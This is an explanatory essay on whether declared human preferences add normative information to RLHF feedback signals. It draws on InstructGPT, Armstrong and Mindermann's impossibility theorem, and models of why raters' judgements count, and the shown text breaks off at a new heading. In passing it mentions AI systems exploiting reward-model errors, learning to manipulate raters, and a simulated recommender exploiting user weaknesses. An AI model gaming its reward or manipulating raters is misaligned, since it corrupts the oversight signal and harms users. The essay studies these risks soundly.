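# Do Declared Human Preferences Add Normative Information to an AI Training Signal?

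## What does it mean to put declared preferences into a feedback signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text and picks up the text's habits, good and bad. Developers then correct the model with a feedback signal, which is whatever training uses to score a system's outputs and so change its behaviour. To produce this signal in RLHF, developers first ask people which of two answers is better. Each reply is a declared preference, which is what a person says they prefer when asked. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does.

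The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them a score to maximise. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one they liked better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which people can recognise but would struggle to demonstrate or write down as a formula. With text, too, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF.

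### One comparison, from the click to the trained system

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain mortgages to a first-time buyer. The model generates a short, plain answer (A) and a longer one with a table (B). A rater (a person who supplies judgements, whether a paid annotator or a user) picks A. The developer stores the question, both answers and the choice as one judgement sample. The sample records only that this rater picked A over B, so both answers may still be wrong about mortgages.

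OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example of what happens next (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The company used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors and asked them to work out what the writer of each prompt had wanted. Each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The team used these pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how contractors would score the answer.

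Getting from clicks to numbers takes an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between the two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Say A's score is 1 higher than B's. Then e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so a rater picks A 73% of the time and B 27%. A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin flip, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the odds of one beating the other. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to both scores changes none of the probabilities. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a high score does not mean "good" in any absolute sense.

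Training uses the formula to infer the gap from the rater's choices. The reward model starts with an estimate of the gap, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. With an estimated gap of 1 in favor of A, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss over all the pairs, and choices that were unlikely under the model's estimate shift the scores more than likely ones.

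On this model, raters err mainly when two answers are close. Christiano and colleagues doubted this because people also make mistakes at a steady rate on easy cases, so they added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Their correction lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the probability at 95%, however wide the gap. It is a small fix for a misspecification, a mismatch between how raters produce judgements and the assumptions built into the learning method.

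InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. (The resemblance to the 73% above is a coincidence: two independent raters who each pick the better answer 73% of the time agree on only about 61% of pairs.)

In the last step, the system writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the system close to its starting point, because too much optimization for the score leads it to exploit the reward model's mistakes. InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts in this step, and no human judged any of the answers for training purposes. By this stage, the click on answer A affects the system only through the reward model's predictions of what raters would have said.

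In a test with the raters split into groups, reward models correctly predicted the choices of raters whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the reward model and train the system directly on the recorded pairs. This changes the engineering much more than the question of how much the pairs should count, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, extends nearly all of his analysis of raters' role to these methods.

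### Other ways to supply the signal

Instead of relying on raters' verdicts, a developer could, for example, use demonstrations, in which people write the answer they want and the model imitates it. InstructGPT used both, starting with demonstrations before moving to comparisons. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) list the drawbacks of demonstrations: good ones must exist, a learner struggles to do better than its demonstrator, and the demonstrator's aim generally cannot be inferred reliably. They add that people often do not act the way they want a machine to act. For example, someone who drives aggressively may still want a cautious self-driving car.

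Developers can also infer preferences from logs of what users do, such as copying the code a chatbot wrote or rephrasing a question in irritation. This behavior is sometimes hard to distinguish from declaring a preference. A thumbs-up is a declaration, but picking one of several generated images seems closer to conduct, because the user is choosing a picture for herself, even if the company also trains on her choice. The field doesn't use the terms consistently either. IEAI (2026), a research brief on preferences in alignment, describes value alignment methods as extrapolating from revealed preferences, and includes training on rankings and comparisons among those methods. The distinction is still worth keeping because what a person chooses can differ from what she prefers, an objection that the economist Amartya Sen raised in 1973 and that Lambert applies to RLHF in *Lecture 8*.

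A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check. *RubricHub* (2026) gives the two standard cases: code that passes its unit tests and a maths solution with the correct final answer. This works when a task has a clear ground truth. For the explanation of mortgages, an automatic check could at best cover the figures.

In AI feedback, another AI model does the judging, often guided by written principles. A common version today uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a given prompt that an AI judge checks one by one. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision where no verifiable reward exists.

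It is hard to say how much of the signal still comes from human raters. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, finds that most large training pipelines rely mainly on binary preference labels. But an AI judge can produce such labels as easily as a person can, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

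All of these substitutes involve human choices. As the essay *Normative assumptions* puts it, "Everything we train an AI on is essentially human answers of some sort." People write the unit tests and draft the principles. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that even with a perfect checker, a developer still has to decide what to reward and how much, for instance whether a correct answer should lose points for being long. Preference labels can also enter indirectly. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the AI judge to agree with pairwise preference labels.

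So there is no non-human signal to compare with the human ones. The useful question is whether one more direct judgement of an output adds anything about how the system ought to behave, beyond what the demonstrations, logs, tests and written principles already provide.

### Normative information

Normative information is information that narrows down what a system ought to do, beyond what facts about the world or human conduct settle. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for three hours every night. He may value the conversations, or he may wish he could stop, and a complete record of his conduct would fit either possibility. A system built to serve him should act differently in the two cases.

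Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They split a person into a reward function (what the person values) and a planner (the more or less rational process that turns those values into behavior), and show that any behavior is compatible with any values, given a suitable planner. Inferring values from behavior therefore requires a normative assumption that no amount of observation can supply. They connect this result to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

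Clicking on answer A to declare a preference is also behaviour, and it counts in A's favour only if we assume that raters tend to pick the better answer. The Bradley–Terry model has this assumption built in. If its sign is reversed, so that raters tend to pick the answer with the lower score, the model fits the same clicks equally well but ranks the answers in the opposite order. Nobody believes the reversed version, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from something other than the clicks.

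An experiment in *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) illustrates what direct judgements might contain. The researchers wrote simple rules for four settings, including a policy for school meals. One group of participants saw photographs of meals and reported whether certain features, such as high sugar content, were present. The researchers then counted any meal with one of these features as breaking the rule. Another group read the rule and said directly whether each meal broke it. In each setting, 20 people from each group labelled each of the 2,000 items.

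The mechanical method found more violations in every setting. The gap in the share of people on the "violation" side averaged about 10 percentage points for clothing and online comments and 20 for meals and pets. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meals when each meal was tested individually. Telling the fact-finding group what the features were for did not close the gap.

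So applying the written rule to the facts did not reproduce the verdicts people gave when asked directly. This would be expected if direct judgements carry normative information that a rule leaves out, perhaps a sense of which breaches matter. The result does not prove that they do, because the people judging violations may simply have been too lenient, and the experiment had no independent standard for the right verdict.

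Information about what raters prefer is easy to mistake for information about whether a system ought to do what they prefer. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* measures the first kind. It compares how much various kinds of feedback help recover raters' aggregated preference in one public dataset, and finds that binary choices already provide most of the information, with numerical scores and written comments adding only a little.

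A judgement can bear on what an assistant should do in two ways. First, it may be evidence of what is good. When a nurse marks an answer about drug doses as dangerous, she could be mistaken, because whether the answer is dangerous doesn't depend on her judgement. Second, the judgement may itself help settle what should be done. If a representative group of users votes that an assistant should address strangers formally, there may have been no right answer until they voted. In Coyne's terms, the first is evidence, which gives a developer reasons because of what people say, and the second is authority, which gives reasons because of who they are.

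### The claim and its critics

The claim that including human judgement in the feedback signal helps alignment has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a system trained with human judgements will never do worse, by the standard of what it ought to do, than the same system trained without them. In the weak form, human judgement usually adds something that the other signals lack. Kaufmann and colleagues hold a version of the weak form when they write that human feedback is "often more closely aligned with the true objective" than rewards that a designer specifies by hand.

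A single case in which added judgements make a system worse refutes the strong form, unless its defenders state conditions that exclude the case. The weak form is compatible with many such cases. Judgements can also carry information without improving the system, since a learning method can misread even a perfectly informative judgement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) attributes to most approaches in the field the more ambitious view that alignment consists in satisfying people's preferences. Neither form requires that view. Someone who thinks an assistant should meet some other standard can still treat raters' judgements as evidence of what that standard requires.

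The strong form has open opponents. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) argues that aligning systems to observed human preferences may bring in biases and limitations, partly because it relies on assumptions, such as representative samples, that practitioners rarely check. Three objections put pressure on both forms:

- Raters' judgements are biased: Lambert warns that a taste for long answers or for flattery passes easily from the data into the finished model.
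- People may have no stable preference to declare, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contend that responses in annotation tasks often reflect no genuine preference at all.
- The signal is open to gaming, whether by raters who misreport what they think or by a system that learns to manipulate them or exploit their mistakes.

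## Do statements about values tell us something that behaviour cannot?

A man eats dessert every night and says he wishes he didn't. An assistant that plans his meals could go by what he does or by what he says. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any values, so no record of his dinners can show whether he values dessert or his health more. Speaking is also behaviour, so the proof covers what he says too and gives the assistant no reason to go by his words instead.

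### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person's life as a series of states, such as a waiter offering the menu, with a choice of actions in each. The model has three parts:

- The reward function R gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person values it.
- The policy π lists what the person would do in every state, including states that never come up.
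- The planner p, which includes all of the person's biases, takes R and outputs π, so p(R) = π.

An observer wants to find a person's reward function R. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy π, so it can predict everything the person does and would learn nothing from further watching. A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, such a planner exists.

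To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R.

This planner describes a man who would order dessert no matter what he valued. In every restaurant, he orders the same thing as someone who loves dessert.

One solution is to fix the planner in advance. Revealed preference theory in economics assumes that people choose rationally, so a man who keeps ordering dessert must want dessert. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces to this theory developers' use of preferences as a proxy for values in RLHF. Newer methods make similar assumptions. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that rational artificial agents can reproduce people's value-based decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that rationality is often a good enough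 approximation, but point out that a person who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

Researchers already knew of two milder versions of the problem. First, behaviour may not reveal whether every reward has been doubled, but this is harmless because the best action stays the same. Second, several reward functions may explain what a rational person does in one environment, but observing that person in more environments can distinguish between the functions. More environments may not help when the planner is also unknown.

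A machine that guesses someone's reward function wrongly can serve them very badly. Its regret is the gap between what it achieves by that person's values and the best it could have achieved. If the largest possible regret is 100 points, then whatever policy the machine adopts, its regret is at least 50 under some reward function that it cannot rule out by observing the person.

### Why simple explanations do not settle it

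Science often faces many theories that fit the same data, and it usually prefers the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference, Occam's razor, would help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and then construct three absurd pairs that are almost as short as any explanation can be:

- **(p_π, 0).** The man values nothing, and his planner outputs π regardless.
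- **(p_g, R_π).** R_π gives 1 to whatever the policy prescribes and 0 to everything else. The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The man values doing exactly what he does.
- **(−p_g, −R_π).** Everything he does has a reward of −1, everything else has 0, and his planner always picks the lowest. He hates everything he does and does it for that reason.

Any program that outputs a compatible pair, including the one a perceptive friend of the man would give, can output the policy with one more step, applying p to R. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs, so each is at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation of the man's behaviour. How many extra lines this takes depends on the programming language, and the proof assumes a "reasonable" language, a term with no agreed definition.

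Flipping signs creates another problem, as in the reversed Bradley–Terry model. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Every explanation of a person therefore has a mirror image that predicts the same behaviour from the opposite values and adds only two minus signs. The mirror image of the friend's account is as detailed as the original, so a rule against crude explanations would not exclude it.

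Opposite values can also produce the same behaviour without a perverse planner. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds four tens. Both versions of Alice are sensible, but their reward functions in this hand are exact opposites. We could tell them apart by inspecting the algorithm in her head, but only if we knew what its parts meant.

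The case against Occam's razor is weaker than Theorem 1, though. The razor misleads us only if the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible account must contain a great deal of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This shows that the sensible account is long, but not that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. Human behaviour is itself complicated, and the shortest way to reproduce it might be to compute what people value and then the mistakes they make. In that case the razor could favour the sensible account. If each extra bit of length halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation only ten bits shorter than its rival starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

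But that would be a lucky fact about how brains work, and it would protect less against the mirror image, because the length of two minus signs depends on the language. Ruling out the three absurd pairs by hand doesn't help much, because one can divide the states into two groups and use a different absurd pair in each.

### How much information is missing

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, restate the result in terms of entropy, written H, which measures an observer's uncertainty in bits. They write H(R,p) > H(π): there is more to learn about the pair than about the policy. The weaker form H(R,p) ≥ H(π) always holds, because the pair determines the policy:

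H(R,p) = H(π) + H(R,p | π)

The last term is how uncertain the observer remains about the pair after learning the whole policy. It is zero only if each policy that could occur can be explained by just one pair.

Suppose a man values either health or dessert, and his planner, the process that turns values into choices, picks either the best option by those values or the worst. If all four combinations are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information. His policy, to eat dessert or decline it, provides only 1. If he eats it, an observer can rule out two combinations, but "values dessert, chooses well" and "values health, chooses badly" both remain. Watching more dinners won't help the observer tell them apart, because both lead to the same choice every time.

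Gorman and Armstrong also assume that anyone who knew both the policy and the planner could work out the reward, leaving aside preferences that could never affect any action. The missing term then reduces to H(p | π), which is uncertainty about how the person goes wrong. An observer who starts out 90% sure that the man chooses well will end up 90% sure that he values dessert. That confidence comes from the observer's assumption about the man's planner, since watching the dinners shows only what he does.

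A simulation in the same paper shows how much can depend on this. A recommender system picks a video each day for users with five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. Matching a preference and matching a weakness affect the chance that a user finishes a video in exactly the same way. Viewing records could therefore reveal all ten numbers without showing which five are the preferences. When a system used all ten to maximise viewing, users finished about 77% of its videos but were worse off than if they had done something else, with an average reward of about −2.4 rather than 0. When a system picked videos using the preferences alone, users finished only 46% of them but gained about 3. The researchers could label the two sets because they had built the users.

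### What the man's statement adds

A policy covers everything a person would do, including what they would say if asked. The observer in Theorem 1 therefore already knows that the man will say he regrets the dessert, and learns nothing new from hearing him say it. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the result as a reason to learn from interactive feedback instead of demonstrations, but a rater's click is also an action, so the proof applies equally to both.

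Adding more text doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers giving an algorithm psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction as well as a record of what people do. One of the simplest explanations of all this data is that people are always rational and that their writings are "speech acts", produced for their effect, like a dishonest politician's speech. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a similar point about rankings. Someone who ranks A above B may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to steer the system, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. Ordinary evidence can sometimes distinguish these cases, as when a comprehension test exposes a misunderstanding, but deciding which motives should count requires a further premise.

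A normative assumption can supply this premise. Armstrong's example is "stated regret is accurate". In the dessert case, a weaker assumption is enough. Suppose that, after allowing for what the man eats, the assistant gives even odds on whether he values health or dessert more. He then says he wishes he didn't eat dessert. What the assistant should conclude depends on how likely it thinks he would be to say this in each case:

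| Assumption about such statements | Chance he says it if he values health more | Chance he says it if he values dessert more | Odds for health afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| They tend to be sincere | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 |
| They are equally likely either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| They tend to be the reverse of the truth | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 to 4 |

The first row multiplies the even odds by 0.8/0.2, which makes health 80% likely. The second row would fit a man who says this because everyone around him is saying it. More statements of this kind don't help us choose between the rows. Three independent statements would move the odds to 64 to 1 in the first row, leave them even in the second, and move them to 1 to 64 in the third.

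An experiment that measures how informative statements are needs something to check them against. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's choices, another received the instructions, and both predicted what the person would pick in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. Predictions from just two past choices were as accurate as those from the instructions. Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty in writing instructions, since AI-generated instructions worked about as well as the choices.

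This is good evidence about prediction, but rules were judged by whether they matched what people went on to choose. Some of the lotteries tested for a well-known pattern in which people change their choices in ways that violate expected utility theory. If someone wrote a rule that corrected this habit and then fell back into it, the rule counted as wrong. The advantage of choices over rules was largest among the people who showed the pattern most. They may have been bad at describing what they wanted, or they may have described how they would like to choose.

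*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes two purposes for attributing preferences to people, predicting their behaviour and satisfying their preferences. A log of the man's dinners would predict tomorrow's dessert better than his regrets do, but that predictive accuracy is not a reason to serve him the dessert.

### Asking people which statements to trust

The assistant could try to learn which row of the table applies by collecting statements that people have labelled as honest or dishonest. Armstrong objects in *Normative assumptions* that this is "just asking humans again, at a meta level." If the man might mislead us about dessert, he might also mislead us when he says he was telling the truth about it. If his sister labels his statements instead, the assistant relies on her biases to correct his. A third person could check the sister's labels, and so on, but at some point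 the developer has to accept somebody's word without checking it.

The essay still sees some use in such labels. It judges that defining human values as whatever machine learning would extract from a large collection of statements, and statements about statements, would be of some use but would probably fail horribly in unusual cases. It proposes that people first teach the system to recognise the emotions and narratives they care about, and only then let it interpret what people say. The system would still be learning from human answers, but the hope is that some questions draw out better answers than others.

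Another proposal, from Sammy Martin's comment on Armstrong's post, is to compare what people do with what they approve of. Martin suggests that if a person's values stay the same while different biases affect their actions and their approval, the differences between the two can help identify the biases. For example, people discount the future more in what they do than in what they say they want. On this view, the man's regret is useful because he feels it in a calmer moment than when the dessert trolley arrives. The method assumes that values vary less than biases between acting and approving, which is itself a normative assumption, and it cannot detect a bias that affects both equally. Martin accepts that people would still have to label some examples of bias, but thinks they might need to label fewer.

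### How far shared assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's values all the time and often agree. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about what someone wants must be using shared assumptions that they could not have got from observation alone.

*Normative assumptions* shows how detailed such assumptions can be. In experiments on anchoring, people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number, and almost everyone calls this a bias. If the seller instead compliments or insults the buyer, and the offer rises or falls by the same amount, that looks less like a mistake. If the exchange is also broadcast to the world, the essay calls the change in price perfectly rational. The effect on the price is the same in all three cases, so our verdict depends on which influences we think ought to matter to a buyer.

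Gorman and Armstrong conclude that learning values has to be at least partly supervised, with normative assumptions as the labelled examples. Many of these assumptions are so obvious that nobody thinks to state them, for example, that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry and that this is bad. They add that programmers may unknowingly build in such assumptions when they correct a system's "obvious" errors.

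The assumptions can also be weak, since the assistant only has to believe that such statements are sincere more often than they are the reverse of the truth. Suppose it gives 50% weight to the first row of the table, 40% to the second and 10% to the third. The chance that the man expresses regret is then 62% if he values health more and 38% if he values dessert more, so his statement raises the probability that he values health more from 50% to 62%. That may be enough to justify offering fruit first, or asking him what he would like the assistant to do.

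It is an open question whether a few assumptions of this kind are enough for human values in general. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, an algorithm learns roughly what a preference is from a handful of labelled examples, and can then use the rest of human literature as information about what people want. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and that some moral feelings about purity use the same mental processes as disgust. The algorithm would then handle the labelled cases correctly but make large errors elsewhere. A more intelligent algorithm would do no better, because the examples don't determine where the boundary between preferences and biases lies.

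Human agreement also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The reply from shared assumptions therefore justifies ordinary practice, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which is only that observation is not enough by itself. Many kinds of inquiry rest on premises that nobody can prove, and few people would refuse to believe the dessert eater just because his sincerity can't be proved. But a false assumption in physics tends to produce predictions that fail, whereas an assistant that wrongly takes the man at his word can predict his dinners and complaints perfectly, so its predictions will never reveal the mistake.

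If a man complains about his habit of eating dessert, his complaint can still add information about his values. An observer who knows only that he eats dessert has to assume how much self-control he has before concluding anything about his values, and people disagree widely about how much self-control others have. After hearing the complaint, the observer can rely on the more widely shared assumption that people who complain about their own habits usually mean it.

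## Why should a rater's judgement count: as delegation, evidence or authority?

The man who regrets his desserts is talking about his own life, but a rater who compares two explanations of mortgages is usually judging an answer meant for somebody else. Even if she is sincere and the learning method correctly infers what she meant by her click, a developer who prefers the other answer still needs a reason to train on her choice.

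Coyne finds three reasons in the research on RLHF for counting a rater's judgement. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, they may provide evidence, or they may have authority as representatives of the public. Developers rarely say which reason they have in mind, although it affects whom they should hire, what they should ask and what they should do when raters disagree with them.

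### Extension

On the extension model, raters try to answer as the designers would. If the designers disagree with a rater, they have no reason to defer to her, because her job was to reproduce their view.

Coyne reads InstructGPT this way. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and favoured applicants who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences".

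A delegated judgement is new to the system, which may have no other access to the designers' opinion of that answer. But it adds nothing to what the designers would have said themselves. Hiring more raters produces more examples of the designers' views, including any mistakes in them. The reason for using people is also purely practical, since the developer could replace the raters without losing anything if an AI judge predicted the designers' verdicts more accurately.

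### Evidence

On the evidence model, a rater may know something the designers don't, so her judgement can give them a reason to change the system even when they disagree with her. Her judgement might be evidence of a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or of what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find an expression offensive.

On questions of fact, Coyne cites Condorcet's jury theorem about majority votes. If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. With eleven raters, this rises to 92%. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right just 32% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that further.

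People who face a particular harm often notice it when outsiders don't, so Coyne argues that a pool of raters meant to detect harms should be diverse rather than representative. In a representative pool of 100 raters, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have only one member.

Coyne's main example of the evidence model is Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. The team let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreeing with anyone's labels. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But the team also said that it was testing training techniques and not trying to define the two words, so it may have had no settled view of what the judgements were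 evidence of.

### Authority

On the authority model, raters' judgements count because of who the raters are, and they give the developer a reason to act even if they aren't evidence of anything. A users' vote on whether an assistant should address strangers formally counts in this way.

A lone rater has no such standing. Coyne thinks that a group of raters, which he calls a "mini-legislature", could acquire it if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consented to their authority. One might object that raters can't have authority over a company that sets up the process and holds them answerable. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies to supervise the government itself.

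Few existing datasets would qualify. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note that earlier projects recruited raters through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They suggest learning from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers try to select members who represent a whole population.

Even methods close to the authority model can leave the developer with a lot of control. One of Coyne's examples is jury learning, a 2022 technique that models how each person in a dataset labels items. The developer then decides which groups determine the result, and in what proportions.

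It is also unclear how often a chatbot needs public authority behind it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) asks whether the people who set an AI's limits coerce users who reject those limits. Any coercion would be indirect, through the AI, and would depend on background conditions, presumably including whether users can use another system. If that matters, the case for public authority is stronger for a system that decides benefit claims than for one of a dozen competing chatbots.

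The models lead Coyne to different advice about how to collect and use judgements:

| | Extension | Evidence of a fact | Evidence of public opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People likely to judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | A random, representative sample |
| What to ask | "Which best fits company policy?" | "Given what you know, is this true?" | "Would most people find this offensive?" | "Should the system be able to produce this?" |
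| How to check | Compare with the designers' labels and with other raters | Compare with other raters | Don't treat disagreement as error | Don't treat disagreement as error |
| How to combine | Usually a single verdict | Usually a single verdict | The share of raters on each side | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a common default |

Under the extension model, the disagreements among InstructGPT's contractors are errors that better training might remove, whereas under the authority model they would show only that people want different things.

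Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why raters across the field often disagree. OpenAI, for example, told its raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own.

### One disputed label

Suppose a user asks how to lose weight quickly before a wedding, and a chatbot explains how to live on water for five days. The designers consider the answer harmless because it includes advice to see a doctor. A rater marks it harmful.

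On the extension model, the rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake. They correct her label and show her the case as a worked example, and if she keeps disagreeing, they stop using her as a rater. The most they can learn from her disagreement is that their instructions were unclear.

On the evidence model, the designers' response to a label depends on what the rater knows. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that an answer is dangerous, and the rater is a dietitian who flags 90% of dangerous diets and 10% of safe ones. If she flags the answer, the odds that it is dangerous rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%. The designers should then change the label and also believe that the answer is probably dangerous. If they instead want to know what the public considers harmful, her expertise matters less, and her label counts as one response in a poll.

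On the authority model, her label is one vote. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen raters vote "harmful", the developer should train the system not to give the answer, even if it still believes the answer is safe. If 60 vote "harmless", she is outvoted, but the vote doesn't show that she was wrong. Coyne does require the raters' verdict to be a reasonable view of what "harmful" means.

A developer can't combine extension with authority, because raters who represent the public have to be independent of the designers. Suppose the company's 100 raters would vote 60–40 for "harmful", but the company first tests them on similar cases and dismisses 30 of the "harmful" voters for disagreeing with the designers. The remaining raters vote 40–30 for "harmless", and the result no longer represents the public. The company could still advertise it as the public's decision. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering",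 because blame for any harm seems to pass to the raters even though the designers kept control.

Evidence and authority can support each other. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court selects jurors at random. Extension and evidence usually conflict, because matching the designers' opinion is a different aim from finding the truth. Coyne makes an exception for designers who want their system to follow the facts or the community's standards, and so hire people for their ability to recognise them.

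That exception might excuse a question he criticises in InstructGPT. OpenAI asked applicants how well they could identify speech that different groups would find sensitive, and he considers this out of place in a process built on extension. But the question made sense if OpenAI itself wanted to avoid offending those groups.

Coyne recommends separating raters' judgements by kind of question and applying a different model to each. Raters' verdicts on drug doses should count as evidence of a fact, and their verdicts on offensive lyrics as evidence of community standards. The company can decide for itself whether its chatbot should sound excited or neutral. Who won the 2020 US election is a matter of fact, but he thinks whether a chatbot should say who won or decline to answer is a question for authority, because that decision calls for democratic input. He leaves open how a developer should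 weigh these separate judgements when they conflict.

### Preferences as a foundation

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences can't be the foundation of alignment because people construct them from values and reasons. A preference only orders two options and omits the reason for the ordering. The rater who picked the plain explanation of mortgages may have wanted something simple, noticed a mistake in the other answer's table, or disliked tables in general. These reasons favour the same answer here but could favour different ones if the table were correct and the reader were an accountant. A system that learns only her choice can't reliably predict what she would endorse in the new case.

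Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are not enough to justify what a system does. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, covers how an agent should satisfy its preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. Some people, for example, want to hurt others. People's preferences also adapt to their circumstances, so someone who has lived under oppression may stop wanting what she was denied.

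Collecting preferences from more people doesn't solve this. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that adding up these answers may be the right way to measure immediate enjoyment. But the total doesn't settle whether a developer should offer the model, because copyright holders also have a claim, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that these holders might deserve a veto.

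Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, and to have the people it affects negotiate those standards. They point out that most raters in RLHF don't report what they want for themselves anyway. A rater who says which answer follows the instructions better is making what they call a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement. She is judging each one as an answer, and may not want to read either herself.

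This critique weakens the case for preferences as the goal of alignment more than the case for raters' judgements as evidence. A system can learn about a standard from a rater's choices even if those choices don't define it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise treats preferences as relevant evidence but not as the final standard. Negotiated standards also need something like Coyne's authority, because the people who negotiate must have some standing to decide.

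Ghafouri and colleagues want to leave less to negotiation. They argue that even coherent preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, and propose that AI systems should aim for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Systems could adapt to people's differing values within those limits.

A fixed set of limits would still depend on human judgement, because people would have to define terms such as honesty. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied open-ended data on people's preferences and found conflicting definitions of even an apparently shared value such as truthfulness. People also disagreed openly about how strict an AI's guardrails should be.

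### Overriding what people say

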